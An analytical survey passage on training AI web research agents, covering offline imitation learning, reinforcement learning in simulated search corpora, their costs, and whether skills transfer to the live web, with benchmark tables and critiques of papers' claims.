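Its question-writing program, DeepForge, starts from a list of ordinary nouns that a language model generates. It searches for each noun and extracts the names of people, organisations and things from the pages it finds, favouring obscure names. For each name, an agent searches for facts and for links to other names, then follows those links to build a graph. DeepSeek-V3.1 writes a question from the graph, and a final step removes clues that would give the answer away.

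One of the resulting questions starts with a material that mummy-like enemies drop in a Zelda game. It leads through an achievement in another game, Honkai: Star Rail, to an item called Sword in the Stone. Wikipedia doesn't cover such details, so a pipeline that writes its questions from Wikipedia could not have produced it.

DeepForge produced 66,000 questions, and proprietary models supplied 33,000 usable runs. To qualify, a run had to reach the right answer, follow the required format and contain between about 8,000 and 131,000 tokens. A judge model also rejected runs in which the agent invented search results or kept a wrong assumption after finding evidence against it. Another filter removed any run in which a tool returned an error or nothing. This makes the examples cleaner, but it also removes failed requests, which are one of the better reasons for using the live web.

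After SFT, the student, based on Qwen3-8B, learns from its own attempts through Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). The student makes several attempts at each task, and a judge model scores them. The two best and the two worst form four pairs, and the team keeps a pair only if its better attempt has a strictly higher score. This gave about 21,000 pairs. For a preferred run $T^+$ and a rejected run $T^-$, training reduces

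$$L(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta_\theta(T^+) - \Delta_\theta(T^-)]\big), \qquad \Delta_\theta(T) = \log \pi_\theta(T) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(T)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model after SFT, and $\Delta_\theta(T)$ measures how much more likely a run has become since then. The function $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the preference. At the start both $\Delta$ values are zero, so the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training raises $\Delta$ to 5 for the preferred run and lowers it to −5 for the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.31. GRPO also compares attempts with one another, but it needs new attempts throughout training, whereas the pairs for DPO are ready before training starts.

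The table compares OffSeeker with WebExplorer-8B, an agent of the same size trained with RL on the live web. BrowseComp-ZH is a Chinese counterpart of BrowseComp with 289 questions. Humanity's Last Exam has very difficult academic questions, and WebWalkerQA tests whether an agent can find information by following links within websites.

| Test | OffSeeker after SFT | OffSeeker after DPO | WebExplorer-8B |
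|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| BrowseComp | 10.6 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 24.2 | 26.6 | 31.8 |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 | 53.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.7 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 | 58.0 |

DPO helped on every test, but it added only four correct answers on GAIA and one on xbench. WebExplorer-8B scores higher on both versions of BrowseComp and on xbench, the three tests that depend most on persistent searching. The paper's subtitle, "Online Reinforcement Learning Is Not All You Need", is fair if it means that an agent can become useful without live RL. The paper's claim to rival 30B agents holds against some older ones, such as WebSailor-32B, but Tongyi DeepResearch scores more than three times as high on BrowseComp.

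Adding more recordings brought diminishing gains. The student scored 19.7 on BrowseComp-ZH when trained on only 2,000 examples and 24.2 when trained on the full SFT set.

The paper lists OffSeeker's search cost as zero, compared with about $350 for a trial in which the team trained an 8B model with live RL for 50 steps. The zero covers only searches during training, not those the team needed to write the questions, record the teacher's runs and produce the attempts for DPO. On a sample of the team's tasks, an agent averaged 11.2 tool calls per task. At that rate, the 33,000 runs the team kept would involve about 370,000 calls, costing roughly $370 if each was a single search. That is about the same as the RL trial, though anyone can reuse the recordings for free.

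### OpenSeeker: questions from the web's links

*OpenSeeker* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2026), from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, focuses mainly on the questions. In March 2026, the team released all of its training data, which it built from about 77 gigabytes of stored web pages and the links between them.

To create a question, their program picks a page at random and follows its links to gather a group of connected pages. It identifies the first page's main subject, which becomes the answer, and extracts related names and facts from the whole group. A language model then writes a question that takes several steps along these connections to answer. The program replaces specific names in the question with vague descriptions so that an agent can't just search for the names.

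Each question has to pass two checks. A strong model must fail to answer it from memory, which shows that it requires research. To confirm that the question can be solved, the same model must answer it correctly when given the extracted facts. This second check guards against broken or ambiguous questions, which vague descriptions can easily produce.

The teacher then researches the questions on the live web. It receives the most recent search result or page in full, but everything older has been summarised by a second model. In the training data, Du and colleagues replace these summaries with the original text, so the student has to predict the teacher's decisions from a longer, messier history than the teacher had. They hope this teaches the student to ignore irrelevant text.

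*OpenSeeker* used 11,700 runs for supervised fine-tuning of a 30B Qwen model. Two months later, *OpenSeeker-v2* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used larger groups of pages, added more tools, and removed any run with too few tool calls. The average run in its training data has about 65 steps, up from 47.

| Agent | Runs in training | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
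| OpenResearcher | 55,000 | 26.3 | – | 65.0 |
| OpenSeeker | 11,700 | 29.5 | 48.4 | 74.0 |
| OpenSeeker-v2 | 10,600 | 46.0 | 58.1 | 78.0 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | not public | 43.4 | 46.7 | 75.0 |

The second version gained 16.5 points on BrowseComp with slightly fewer examples, so the choice of examples mattered more than their number here. Du and colleagues didn't test the three changes separately, so it is unknown which of them produced the gain. The size of the gain is also a little uncertain, because the first version was tested on only 200 of the BrowseComp questions.

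That small sample also weakens a comparison with OpenResearcher. Du and colleagues cite OpenSeeker's higher scores as evidence that recording runs on the real web helps an agent generalise. With only 200 questions, its 3.2-point lead on BrowseComp could be due to chance. The nine-point lead on xbench is more impressive, but the two projects used different questions and starting models, and either difference could explain it.

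### Inheriting the teacher's habits

A student model that learns by imitation copies whatever its teacher does, including what the teacher does badly. If the teacher often opens the same page twice, the student will learn to do so too. The student also learns only from situations that the teacher got into, so when it makes a mistake the teacher would not have made, it has no example of how to recover.

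Keeping only correct runs creates another problem, because most of the training data then covers what the teacher already does well. In Li and colleagues' data, the teacher succeeded on nearly every attempt at about 30% of the questions. With 16 attempts each, these questions would supply about 29,000 of the 55,000 training runs. The teacher almost always failed on more than 20% of the questions, which would supply hardly any runs. RL can make some use of such questions, and they made up most of QUEST's RL stage.

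Recorded runs can also cover too narrow a range of tasks. Dong, Xiao and colleagues (June 2026) argue in *S1-DeepResearch* that most existing datasets teach an agent to find a short answer but give it little practice in planning, combining evidence or writing reports. Their dataset adds runs that exercise these skills, and they report the best results among open models of similar size across 20 tests.

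There are several replies to the objection. Researchers can filter out some bad habits, as OffSeeker does with its judge model, and DPO lets the student learn from its own mistakes. A student can also surpass its teacher in some respects, as QUEST-30B did at citations and reports. In OpenResearcher, runs that ended in a wrong answer were as useful for training as correct ones, so the student seems to learn how to search even from the teacher's failed runs.

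OpenSeeker-v2 is the best evidence that imitation can produce a strong research agent. Trained with SFT alone, it beat Tongyi DeepResearch on all four tests in Du and colleagues' comparison, even though Tongyi DeepResearch also had RL and a further round of pre-training. Du and colleagues give no scores for the teacher model, so the result doesn't show that a student can outperform the model it imitates.

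It also doesn't show that RL would have added nothing. The same comparison includes two 30B agents, WebSailor-V2 and WebLeaper, with and without RL. On BrowseComp, WebSailor-V2 scored 24.4 after SFT and 35.3 after RL, and WebLeaper scored 27.7 and 38.8. The smaller DeepDive-9B gained much less from RL, going from 5.6 to 6.3 in the figures that *OffSeeker* gives. A gain of about 11 points makes RL worthwhile if a project can provide the searches without paying or waiting for them.

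## Learning by reward inside a simulated search environment

A project that runs its own search engine over stored pages can use RL without paying for each search or waiting for outside services. Supporters of RL believe that an agent improves most through its own rewarded attempts, which expose its mistakes and let it discover strategies that no teacher demonstrated. However, RL requires many searches. If a model attempts each of 128 questions eight times, with 50 searches per attempt, it makes over 51,000 searches for a single weight update.

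The search engine also has to be dependable. GRPO compares attempts at the same question, so if a page fails to load in one of them, training may push the model away from a good plan. On this view, only a simulation can supply millions of searches affordably and with few accidental failures. The simulation can use real pages the researchers fetched in advance, fictional pages a language model wrote beforehand, or results a language model generates while the agent searches.

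### Search-R1 and its short searches

Search-R1, which Jin and colleagues released in 2025, was an early attempt to train a search agent with RL on a local document collection. According to *SearchGym*, it searched a 2018 snapshot of Wikipedia and trained on two existing datasets, Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Natural Questions contains real Google queries, most of which can be answered from a single Wikipedia page. HotpotQA questions typically require combining facts from two pages.

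Questions like these don't require much searching. To estimate the cost of RL on 30,000 questions, *SearchGym* assumes an average of three searches per attempt, whereas Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* describes research tasks that often take more than 100. An agent rewarded after two or three searches gets no practice at following a plan through dozens of steps or noticing that a guess it made 40 steps earlier was wrong.

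A model can sometimes answer from memory and earn the same reward as if it had searched. The 2018 snapshot largely overlaps with the text used to pre-train modern models, and Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models that Search-R1 started from, can answer 41% of the questions in the trivia test TriviaQA from memory.

The questions and the snapshot also came from different projects and don't always match. If a reference answer is out of date, or the page that supports it is missing, the agent can research a question well and receive no reward. *SearchGym* attributes the collapse of one Search-R1 run to this mismatch. The run's public logs show the reward becoming erratic and then falling after about 160 training steps.

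Bad data may be only part of the explanation. Search-R1, trained from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, averages 39.7 on seven standard question-answering tests with GRPO and 52.6 with PPO, an older algorithm. Both versions presumably used the same questions and snapshot, so the choice of algorithm made a large difference too.

### How LiteResearcher builds its questions and pages

LiteResearcher, released in April 2026, avoids much of the mismatch because Qu and colleagues built its questions and its corpus together, in four steps:

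1. A language model reads an article from Wikipedia or BBC News and writes questions about specific facts in it, such as dates, names and amounts.
2. A model checks each question against seven conditions. For example, the question must make sense without the article and have a short answer that someone can verify. It can't contain words like "latest" or "currently", because its answer would change.
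3. The program deletes the original article from the corpus.
4. The program sends the question to a live search engine once, fetches the related pages and adds them to the corpus.

Once the article is deleted, the agent has to find the answer another way. For example, one question is how many stations the southeast section of Edmonton's Valley Line had when it opened in November 2023. Without the article that gives the total, the agent may have to gather the stations from several pages and count them. Other questions require it to identify something from several clues, check one source against another, or calculate a figure. Qu and colleagues argue that a wide enough range of pages will produce this variety by itself, so the questions don't need an elaborate design. They still add some multi-step questions, which a separate program writes from a graph of linked facts.

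Deleting a page could also make a question unanswerable if no other page contains the answer. The project's difficulty filter should remove most of these questions, because it drops any question the model fails on all eight attempts.

The corpus started with about 10 million pages and grew to about 32 million over two rounds of fetching. Search programs often split a page into passages and make a vector for each, so that a query can match a single paragraph. LiteResearcher makes only one vector per page, from the title and a summary. This makes the index about ten times smaller and lets it serve hundreds of attempts at once. But the summary may omit a detail deep in a long page, so the agent has to guess that the page might contain it and open the page to check.

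The retriever uses the embedding model BGE-M3 to match pages by both overall meaning and weighted individual terms. The term weights help when the agent searches for an exact name. A search takes about 0.15 seconds, compared with 1.5 through Serper. Opening a stored page takes 0.17 seconds, compared with 7.9 through Jina.

### How LiteResearcher trains

LiteResearcher first trains a 4B Qwen model to imitate 68,231 successful runs by Tongyi DeepResearch. These runs were short, averaging 8.7 turns. After this training, the model often got stuck in loops, sending the same query or opening the same page until it reached its limit. Qu and colleagues had removed any Tongyi DeepResearch run that repeated a call more than three times, so the model can't simply have copied the worst cases. RL discourages such loops directly, because an attempt that never reaches an answer earns no reward.

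The reward is 1 if a judge model accepts the final answer and 0 otherwise. RL has two stages, with 10,398 questions in the first and 16,199 in the second. Before each stage, the researchers keep only the questions that the model answers correctly in one to seven of eight attempts. They repeat this filter because a question that the model once found hard may have become easy. The second stage raises the maximum length of an attempt from 32,000 to 48,000 tokens.

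The program uses each batch of attempts for one update, then discards it. Some projects reuse a batch for several updates to save computation, but in the later updates the model learns from attempts made by a slightly outdated version of itself. Generating a new batch for every update avoids this problem but requires many more searches.

The table shows how the model's scores changed. All of these tests used live search.

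| Test | Before training | After SFT | After RL | Tongyi DeepResearch (teacher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 28.2 | 55.6 | 71.3 | 70.9 |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 21.0 | 64.3 | 78.0 | 75.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 29.6 | 60.9 | 72.7 | 72.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.1 | 17.2 | 22.0 | 32.9 |
| BrowseComp | 1.8 | 9.5 | 20.3 | 43.4 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 8.3 | 14.9 | 28.4 | 46.7 |

RL raised a 4B student model to the level of its 30B teacher on the first three tests. Qu and colleagues conclude that RL was the main source of the agent's ability, but their figures only partly support this. Imitation added more points than RL on the first four tests in the table, and RL added more only on the two versions of BrowseComp, which require the most persistent searching.

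BrowseComp is also where the student remains furthest behind its teacher. Its questions can require more than 20 pages, which often fill the small model's context window. When a second model condensed earlier steps to save space, the BrowseComp score rose from 20.3 to 27.5 on a sample of 400 questions.

One BrowseComp run shows how persistent the agent had become. The question asks for an author who fits six clues, including parents who belonged to the National Rifle Association and a recurring nightmare about a wolf. In its first turn, the model identifies the nightmare as the most distinctive clue, but it searches for the more common ones first. Over the next hundred turns, it rules out more than 20 people, including Stephen King and J.K. Rowling. At turn 113 it searches for the nightmare and finds an interview with Melissa Marr, who also fits the other clues. The run took 35 searches and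 47 page visits. An agent limited to ten calls could not have recovered from so many wrong guesses, although this one could have avoided most of them by searching for the nightmare first.

### The bill LiteResearcher avoided

During RL, LiteResearcher's agents made 73.2 million tool calls. Qu and colleagues estimate what these would have cost through commercial services.

| Service | Calls | Price per 1,000 calls | Cost |
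|---|---|---|---|
| Search through Serper | 45.8 million | $1 | $45,802 |
| Search through SerpAPI | 45.8 million | $5 | $229,012 |
| Page reading through Jina | 27.4 million | about $0.50 | $13,709 |

A live run would therefore have cost about $59,500 with the cheaper search service and $242,700 with the more expensive one. The original DR Tulu could have made at most about 10 million calls in its whole final run. LiteResearcher trained for over 700 steps. If each step used 128 questions with eight attempts at each, it made about 100 calls per attempt, far more than in the teacher's runs. However, a single turn can contain several queries, and the agent learned to send more of them at once as training went on.

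The estimate is probably too high for a well-run live project. Eight attempts at the same question will often begin with the same query, and a cache would let the project pay for it only once. QUEST and DR Tulu used caches for this reason.

The paper lists the cost of LiteResearcher's own calls as $0, which excludes the machines that stored and searched the corpus. Building the corpus took about 220,000 live searches with roughly 100 results each, which Qu and colleagues price at $220. That covers finding the pages but not fetching them. At the price they quote for Jina, fetching 22 million pages would cost about $11,000, although a team with its own crawler could pay much less. The teacher's runs also used live search. Even with these additional costs, simulation would have saved tens of thousands of dollars, and the corpus can be reused for the next run.

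At the speeds that Qu and colleagues measured, 73.2 million calls would involve about 79,000 hours of waiting if made live and 3,200 hours if made locally. With 500 calls in progress at a time, the live calls would take nearly seven days and the local ones six and a half hours. A week's delay would be tolerable, but it would be difficult to find services that accept so many requests at once, for days, without failing.

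### DR-Anything and DR Tulu 2

Ai2 had that difficulty with the original DR Tulu. On December 1, 2026, it released a successor, the agent DR-Tulu2-4B, trained entirely in simulated environments built by a program called DR-Anything.

Chen and colleagues begin with a collection of documents and a set of seeds, which can be names, facts, user queries or documents users have clicked on. A deep research agent explores the collection from each seed and gathers evidence that the agent in training won't be given. From this evidence it writes a question and a verifier to grade answers. DR-Anything then simulates the queries an agent would be likely to try when working on the question, runs them once on the live web, and adds the resulting pages to the local corpus.

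Suppose the collection contains company filings and the seed is the name of a shipping firm. The agent might notice that the firm changed how it values its ships and write a question about the effect on profits. Someone trying to answer it would probably also search for news about the firm, rivals' filings and explanations of depreciation. Most of those pages don't contain the answer, but they belong in the simulation as distractors because a researcher on the live web would have to sort through them.

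This step addresses a weakness in simpler collections. LiteResearcher fetches pages using the question itself, which covers an agent's likely first search better than later ones. In OpenResearcher, an agent that follows a wrong idea gets whatever the 15 million background pages contain on the subject. With simulated queries, the agent gets results closer to those it would find on the live web when following a wrong idea, so it can practise recognising and abandoning such ideas.

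Chen and colleagues built environments for general web search, financial filings and scientific literature, and trained one model in all three, one after another. The verifiers work for research tasks as well as questions with a single short answer. Ai2 reports that as few as 100 questions were enough to improve an agent at a new kind of research task.

The model started from Qwen3.5-4B and learned only through RL, without imitating a teacher's runs. This is possible because recent models can already call tools and sometimes succeed, which is enough for GRPO to start working. Another agent wrote the questions and verifiers, but the model had to find its own way of answering the questions.

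Each attempt could include up to 150 tool calls and 128,000 tokens. Ai2 says that earlier open agents trained with between 16,000 and 64,000 tokens and, in some cases, as few as ten calls. A model that trains with ten calls cannot learn what to do after the tenth, so the higher limit expands what RL can teach. It would also have made searching the live web during training much more expensive.

### Results on ten tests

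Training raised the model's average score on ten tests of general web search, finance and science from 30.8 to 49.3, according to a summary of Ai2's announcement on the French news site Le Fil IA (*DR Tulu 2*, 2026).

| Agent | Parameters | Average over ten tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B before training | 4 billion | 30.8 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch with a page summariser | 30 billion | 39.6 |
| DR-Tulu2-4B | 4 billion | 49.3 |
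| Qwen3.5-397B | 397 billion | 50.2 |

DR-Tulu2-4B scored highest among open deep research agents on nine of the ten tests. On the tenth, BrowseComp-Plus, it scored 53.1 and the best open agent scored 53.6. It scored 57.8 on FinSearchComp, a test of financial research, and 39.0 on FrontierScience-Research, a test of research-style science problems.

DR-Tulu2-4B's lead of 9.7 points over Tongyi DeepResearch partly reflects the choice of tests. Tongyi DeepResearch specialises in finding hard facts, and on BrowseComp its usual score of 43.4 is only slightly below DR-Tulu2-4B's 44.6. Matching it there with less than a seventh of the parameters is still impressive, though this is partly due to DR-Tulu2-4B's starting model, which is newer than the one behind LiteResearcher. The gain of 18.5 points over the untrained model is better evidence for the training, and shows that a small model can improve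 a great deal through RL without any imitation.

### What the $17.52 covers

Ai2 puts the search fees for training at $17.52 in simulation and $4,548 on the live web. The simulation fee covers the one-time searches that gather pages for the corpus. At a dollar per thousand searches, the two sums would buy about 17,500 and 4.5 million searches. Ai2 says a single run can generate roughly 10 million queries, so the live-web fees could be higher than $4,548.

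Neither sum includes the pipeline's other costs. A deep research agent has to explore the documents and write every question and verifier, which could easily cost more than $17.52 in model calls. GPUs have to run the attempts of the agent being trained and update its weights. The local search engine and any judge model that grades the answers each need their own hardware. The final tests run on the live web, so they incur search fees again.

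The saving of about $4,500 is therefore probably small relative to the whole budget, as search fees were for the original DR Tulu. A research group that can afford the GPUs can probably afford the searches for one run, though perhaps not for 20 experimental runs.

The time saved is more important. An attempt in simulation waited an average of 0.8 seconds for its searches, compared with 186 seconds on the live web. For an attempt with 100 searches, that is 8 milliseconds per search instead of nearly two seconds. GPUs cost the same when idle, so the delay makes training more expensive as well as slower.

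Simulation also lets a team speed up training by adding hardware. Ai2's chart shows updates per hour in simulation rising as the number of GPUs running attempts goes from 16 to 256, while live training levels off. The line for live training is calculated from a limit of 300 requests per second, so a team whose contract allows more requests could go faster. A local search engine has limits too, so at some point a team would also have to add machines for searching, although Chen and colleagues call the throughput of simulation "unbounded".

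### SearchGym's fictional world

LiteResearcher and DR-Anything fill their simulations with real pages. *SearchGym* describes an environment where everything is made up, including the people, cities and organisations. The model can't answer from memory because the facts don't exist anywhere else, and the reference answers can't go out of date.

Its program starts with a list of allowed entity types and relationships. For example, a person can have one spouse, and a city belongs to one country. The program then creates about 3,600 fictional entries that follow these rules, and a language model writes a Wikipedia-style page for each. Every page has its own address and one of several layouts, so the agent can search for pages and open them much as it would on the web.

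The program then checks that the agent can get from one entry to the next by searching. For each link between two entries, it generates 15 search queries and keeps the link only if at least five return the linked page. A question follows a chain of up to 12 links. Harder questions join two chains, for example by asking which of two people is older when the agent must first identify them. The program produced about 41,000 questions, and the agent practises on the simpler ones first.

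Since every link has passed the check, a wrong answer is much more likely to come from a mistake by the agent than from a search engine failure. This makes the reward less noisy than in Search-R1. On the seven question-answering tests mentioned earlier, the SearchGym agent based on Qwen2.5-7B averages 58.6, higher than both versions of Search-R1.

The results on harder research are less impressive. The best SearchGym agent, based on Qwen3-8B, scores 50.5 on GAIA and 56.0 on xbench-DeepSearch with four attempts at each question (pass@4). LiteResearcher, with half as many parameters, reached about 68 on GAIA during training with one attempt at each question. The different starting models may explain some of this gap, but SearchGym's world of 3,600 tidy pages may also be too simple for an agent to learn everything that GAIA requires.

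Agents trained on a small collection may also learn shortcuts that work only in the simulator. *VideoResearchAgent* (2026), a project on agents that answer questions by finding and watching online videos, warns that this can happen when the relevant items in a fixed corpus keep appearing near the top of the results with few distractors. SearchGym looks particularly vulnerable, since its agents go through 41,000 questions about the same 3,600 pages up to five times and could memorise some of the invented facts.

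SearchGym's own test is harder to interpret because its questions are new but come from the same fictional world used in training. The Qwen3-8B agent answers 75.0% of the simple questions correctly, compared with 17.6% before training and 69.4% for the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2. On the complex questions, it scores 40.6%, compared with 47.6% for DeepSeek-V3.2. The improvement is too large to be mostly memory, but the trained agent had an advantage over DeepSeek-V3.2, which had not seen this world before. The agent's scores on GAIA and xbench don't have this problem.

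### A language model as the search engine

ZeroSearch (Sun et al., 2025) replaces stored pages with a second language model trained to imitate a search engine. The agent sends this model a query, and the model writes a set of results. Nobody has to collect a corpus, and the agent can search for anything.

One objection to this approach is that the search results aren't true to the web. Qu and colleagues say it sacrifices the fidelity of individual pages, and *SearchGym* considers it often insufficient for long and complex tasks. In *SearchGym*'s comparison, a ZeroSearch agent based on Qwen2.5-7B averages 39.9 on the seven question-answering tests, level with the weaker version of Search-R1 and nearly 19 points below SearchGym.

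Invented search results could mislead an agent in several ways. If the agent searches for evidence that a novelist was born in Lisbon, the simulator may generate a snippet confirming it, and the agent learns that its guesses tend to be right. The simulator may also contradict something it generated 50 calls earlier. With GRPO, eight attempts at one question may encounter eight different versions of the facts, so some of the differences in reward would come from the simulator rather than from how well the agent searched.

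Alibaba's Qwen Team takes the idea much further in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), released in June. It trained two models, with 35 and 397 billion parameters, to simulate seven kinds of environment, including web search, a computer's command line and an Android phone. The simulator, which the team calls a language world model, predicts the observation $o_t$ that the agent's action $a_t$ would produce in a real environment:

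$$\hat{o}_t = f_\phi(c,\ o_{<t},\ a_{\le t})$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the simulator's weights, $o_{<t}$ for everything the environment has returned so far, and $a_{\le t}$ for the agent's actions up to and including the current one. The simulator doesn't receive the agent's reasoning, just as a real search engine wouldn't. The remaining input, $c$, is a set of instructions that describes the environment and can specify how the simulator should behave.

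*Qwen-AgentWorld* trains a simulator on more than 10 million recorded interactions with real environments. The model first learns from raw sequences of actions and results. It then learns to reason about what should happen before predicting it, and finally reinforcement learning rewards accurate predictions. A judge model tests the simulator by comparing its predictions with what the real environment returned. This checks fidelity more directly than an agent's final scores can, although a plausible search result can still contain a false fact.

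The team answers the fidelity objection by arguing that control matters more than exact imitation. It says the simulation is "Not for Cost Reduction", which a rough calculation supports. If each set of results were 500 tokens long, a model would have to write about 23 billion tokens to handle LiteResearcher's 45.8 million searches, whereas results in a stored index only have to be looked up.

A world model lets researchers change the environment with a sentence. One example in *Qwen-AgentWorld* is an instruction to "hide the answer from the web_search responses". Suppose the agent must find out when a bridge opened. An ordinary snippet might give the year, and the agent would learn to answer from snippets alone. With this instruction, the simulated snippet might give the bridge's length and designer but leave out the date, so the agent has to open a page or try another query. Researchers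 can also request conditions that rarely occur in practice, such as a disk that fills up halfway through an installation.

The team reports that controlled simulation improved results on WideSearch, a test of gathering information from many sources, and on two tests of general tool use. The case for controlled simulation is strongest where training in the real environment would be impossible or dangerous, as with private company systems or irreversible actions.

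The case is weaker for web research because real pages also allow a good deal of control. LiteResearcher deletes the easiest source, and DR-Anything chooses which distractors the agent will meet. A program could also shorten snippets or remove the answer from them, although it would miss paraphrases that a language model would catch. Researchers can therefore create many harder searches without giving up true facts and consistent pages, and they could reserve a world model for the conditions that a stored corpus can't reproduce.

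## Do skills learned in simulation carry over to the live web?

Cheap, fast training in simulation is of little use if the agent then does badly on the live web. The sim-to-real gap is the live-web performance an agent can lose by training in simulation instead of on the live web. For DR Tulu 2, Ai2 reports "no observed sim-to-real gap". The best comparisons so far broadly support this for simulations that contain suitable pages, but only a few such comparisons exist, and none was designed to test how an agent handles failed pages or very recent facts.

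### What a fair comparison needs

To measure the gap between training in simulation and training on the live web, researchers have to train two copies of the same model, one in each setting, with the same questions, reward, tools and number of updates. They then run the same tests on both copies on the live web, ideally in the same week.

To compare an agent trained in simulation with one trained on the live web, researchers have to test both with the same search engine, because the engine itself affects the scores. *MM-DeepResearch* (2026), a project on agents that search with both images and text, compared offline and online search at test time. On the image-question test MMSearch, online search scored 67.8 and offline search scored 62.7. If one agent took the test offline and the other online, a difference of this size could easily be mistaken for an effect of training.

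The training questions can also favour one copy. If researchers write them from their own stored pages, a commercial search service may not find those pages, and the live copy will earn fewer rewards. If the stored pages lack the evidence needed to answer the questions, the simulated copy is at a disadvantage. Two RL runs with identical settings can finish a few points apart by chance, so researchers should ideally train each copy several times.

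Three projects come reasonably close to this standard: DR Tulu 2, Qwen-AgentWorld and *ProMMSearchAgent* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026). *ProMMSearchAgent* describes an agent that answers questions about pictures.

| Source | Test | Before training | Trained live | Trained in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Live-web average | 27.5 | 35.4 | 38.2 |
| *Qwen-AgentWorld* | WideSearch | – | 45.6 | 50.3 |
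| Yan and colleagues | Average of five image-question tests | 26.0 | 50.7 | 48.8 |

### DR Tulu 2: simulation slightly ahead

Chen and colleagues compared training in simulation with training on the live web across all three of their environments. Simulation training raised the live-web score by 10.7 points, and live training raised it by 7.9. These figures are separate from the ten-test results for the finished DR-Tulu2-4B. The untrained model averaged 27.5 in this comparison and 30.8 in the ten-test results, so the tests or settings must differ.

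The result is good evidence against a large gap, but weaker evidence that simulation is better. At this level of accuracy, each agent would need to answer roughly 2,300 questions to distinguish a 2.8-point difference from chance, or fewer if the two agents tend to get the same questions right. This estimate doesn't account for random variation between training runs.

Simulation could also have had a real advantage here. Live searches sometimes fail, which adds noise to the rewards. The questions also come from documents in the local corpus, whereas a commercial search service might rank an old company filing low or miss it altogether. The live copy would then fail on questions that the simulated copy could solve. That would make simulation better for practising on these questions, but perhaps not on questions written for the live web.

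The simulation is also unusually close to the live web. DR-Anything fetches the live results of likely queries, so an agent will often see the same pages it would have seen there. Agents can evidently learn from a good snapshot of the web, but this doesn't mean that every local collection would work.

### ProMMSearchAgent: live training slightly ahead

Yan and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles images and text, for one epoch (a single pass through their 6,549 training questions). The settings were identical except that one copy's text searches went to Google through Serper and the other's went to a stored copy of Wikipedia from 2025. Both copies used the same stored results for image searches, so the experiment varied only the text search.

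The copy trained live finished 1.88 points ahead of the copy trained locally. Local training produced 92% of the improvement that live training did. Yan and colleagues note that the local copy reached over 96% of the live copy's accuracy, but that figure is less informative because it includes the 26.0 points the model already scored before training.

Even this small gap may be due to chance. MMSearch, one of the five tests, has only 171 questions. If each test counts equally, 16 more correct answers on MMSearch would raise the average by 1.9 points.

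If the gap is real, extra training in simulation can make up for it. After a second epoch of local training, the agent averaged about 53, above the live copy's score after one epoch. Tool calls took about 100 minutes per epoch on the live web and under eight locally, so two local epochs would still take far less tool-call time than one live epoch, though they would need about twice as much GPU work. (Yan and colleagues call local training 13.1 times faster, but that ratio covers only tool calls.) The live copy would presumably have improved with a second epoch too, but the comparison stops after one, so it doesn't show whether the gap would have grown.

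Yan and colleagues credit the successful transfer to their reward. The training questions come from news sites, and Wikipedia can't answer many of them, so an agent training on a local copy of Wikipedia might learn little from a reward for correct answers alone. They therefore base a fifth of the reward on whether the agent was right to use a tool. To judge this, they have the model attempt each question eight times without tools before training, and label the question as requiring a tool if every attempt fails.

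The paper's ablation casts doubt on this explanation. A copy trained locally without this part of the reward averaged 52.6 on the five tests, compared with 52.8 for the full version. The copy used a tool on nearly every question, so the extra reward did make the agent more selective about using tools. But most of the agent's accuracy carried over without that reward.

In another experiment, Yan and colleagues took 246 questions on which the agent had searched for text and replaced Google's results with results from the local collection, keeping the agent's queries the same. Accuracy fell from 64.1% to 56.1%. They consider this proof that the agent had not adapted too closely to its local retriever. The result does show that the agent's queries work on Google, but Google would probably return better results than a Wikipedia index for almost anyone's queries. A better test would run the queries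 from both the live and local copies of the agent through Google.

The agent can make at most nine tool calls per question, so the result is reassuring for short searches but might not hold for research that takes 100 searches.

### Qwen-AgentWorld: a deliberately harder simulation

*Qwen-AgentWorld* compares training an agent on real search with training it on a search engine simulated by a language model. The agent trained in simulation scored 4.7 points higher on WideSearch. The agent read full pages more often after one kind of training and less often after the other.

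The team's control over the simulator could explain both findings. Telling the simulator to keep answers out of the search results forces an agent to open pages, and reading more pages should help it on a test that requires details from many sources.

This comparison shows that well-chosen difficulty can help, but not what an agent would lose by training in a simulator built only to imitate the web. A live version with the answers removed from the excerpts would show how much of the 4.7 points came from the added difficulty and how much from using a simulator.

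### Comparisons that change too much at once

*SearchGym* compares its agent with ASearcher, which was trained on the live web. With four attempts at each question, the SearchGym agent based on Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.9 points higher on GAIA and 17 points higher on xbench-DeepSearch. It also made fewer searches, averaging 3.7 to ASearcher's 5.9.

The lead on GAIA is four questions out of 103. The lead on xbench is harder to attribute to chance, but the two projects used different training questions and methods as well as different environments. The paper's conclusion that simulation is "a better methodology" is therefore too strong. The paper also lists local and live versions of ASearcher, which should be more alike than the two projects are, and their results are mixed.

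The same problem affects any comparison of LiteResearcher with AgentCPM-Explore, an agent trained on the live web. Their data and training recipes also differ, so a higher score for either could come from better questions or a better teacher. If a small agent trained in simulation outscores one trained on the live web, then live training isn't necessary for a good result, but we still don't know how well the same agent would have done with it.

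Other projects train agents on a stored collection and test them on the live web, but don't train a second agent on the live web for comparison. *SAGE* trained agents with searches over Wikipedia and tested them with Google. On GAIA, its training questions led to scores 36% higher than those from the best existing dataset for a 3B model, and 50% higher for a 7B model. These gains come from better questions, but they remained after the switch to Google. *SearchMaster* (2026), in which a model writes and solves its own tasks, trains on OpenResearcher's 15 million pages and includes five live-web tests.

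These results, together with the live-web gains of OpenResearcher and LiteResearcher, make it very unlikely that agents learn only the quirks of their local retriever. They don't measure how much was lost in the transfer, because that requires a live copy to compare against.

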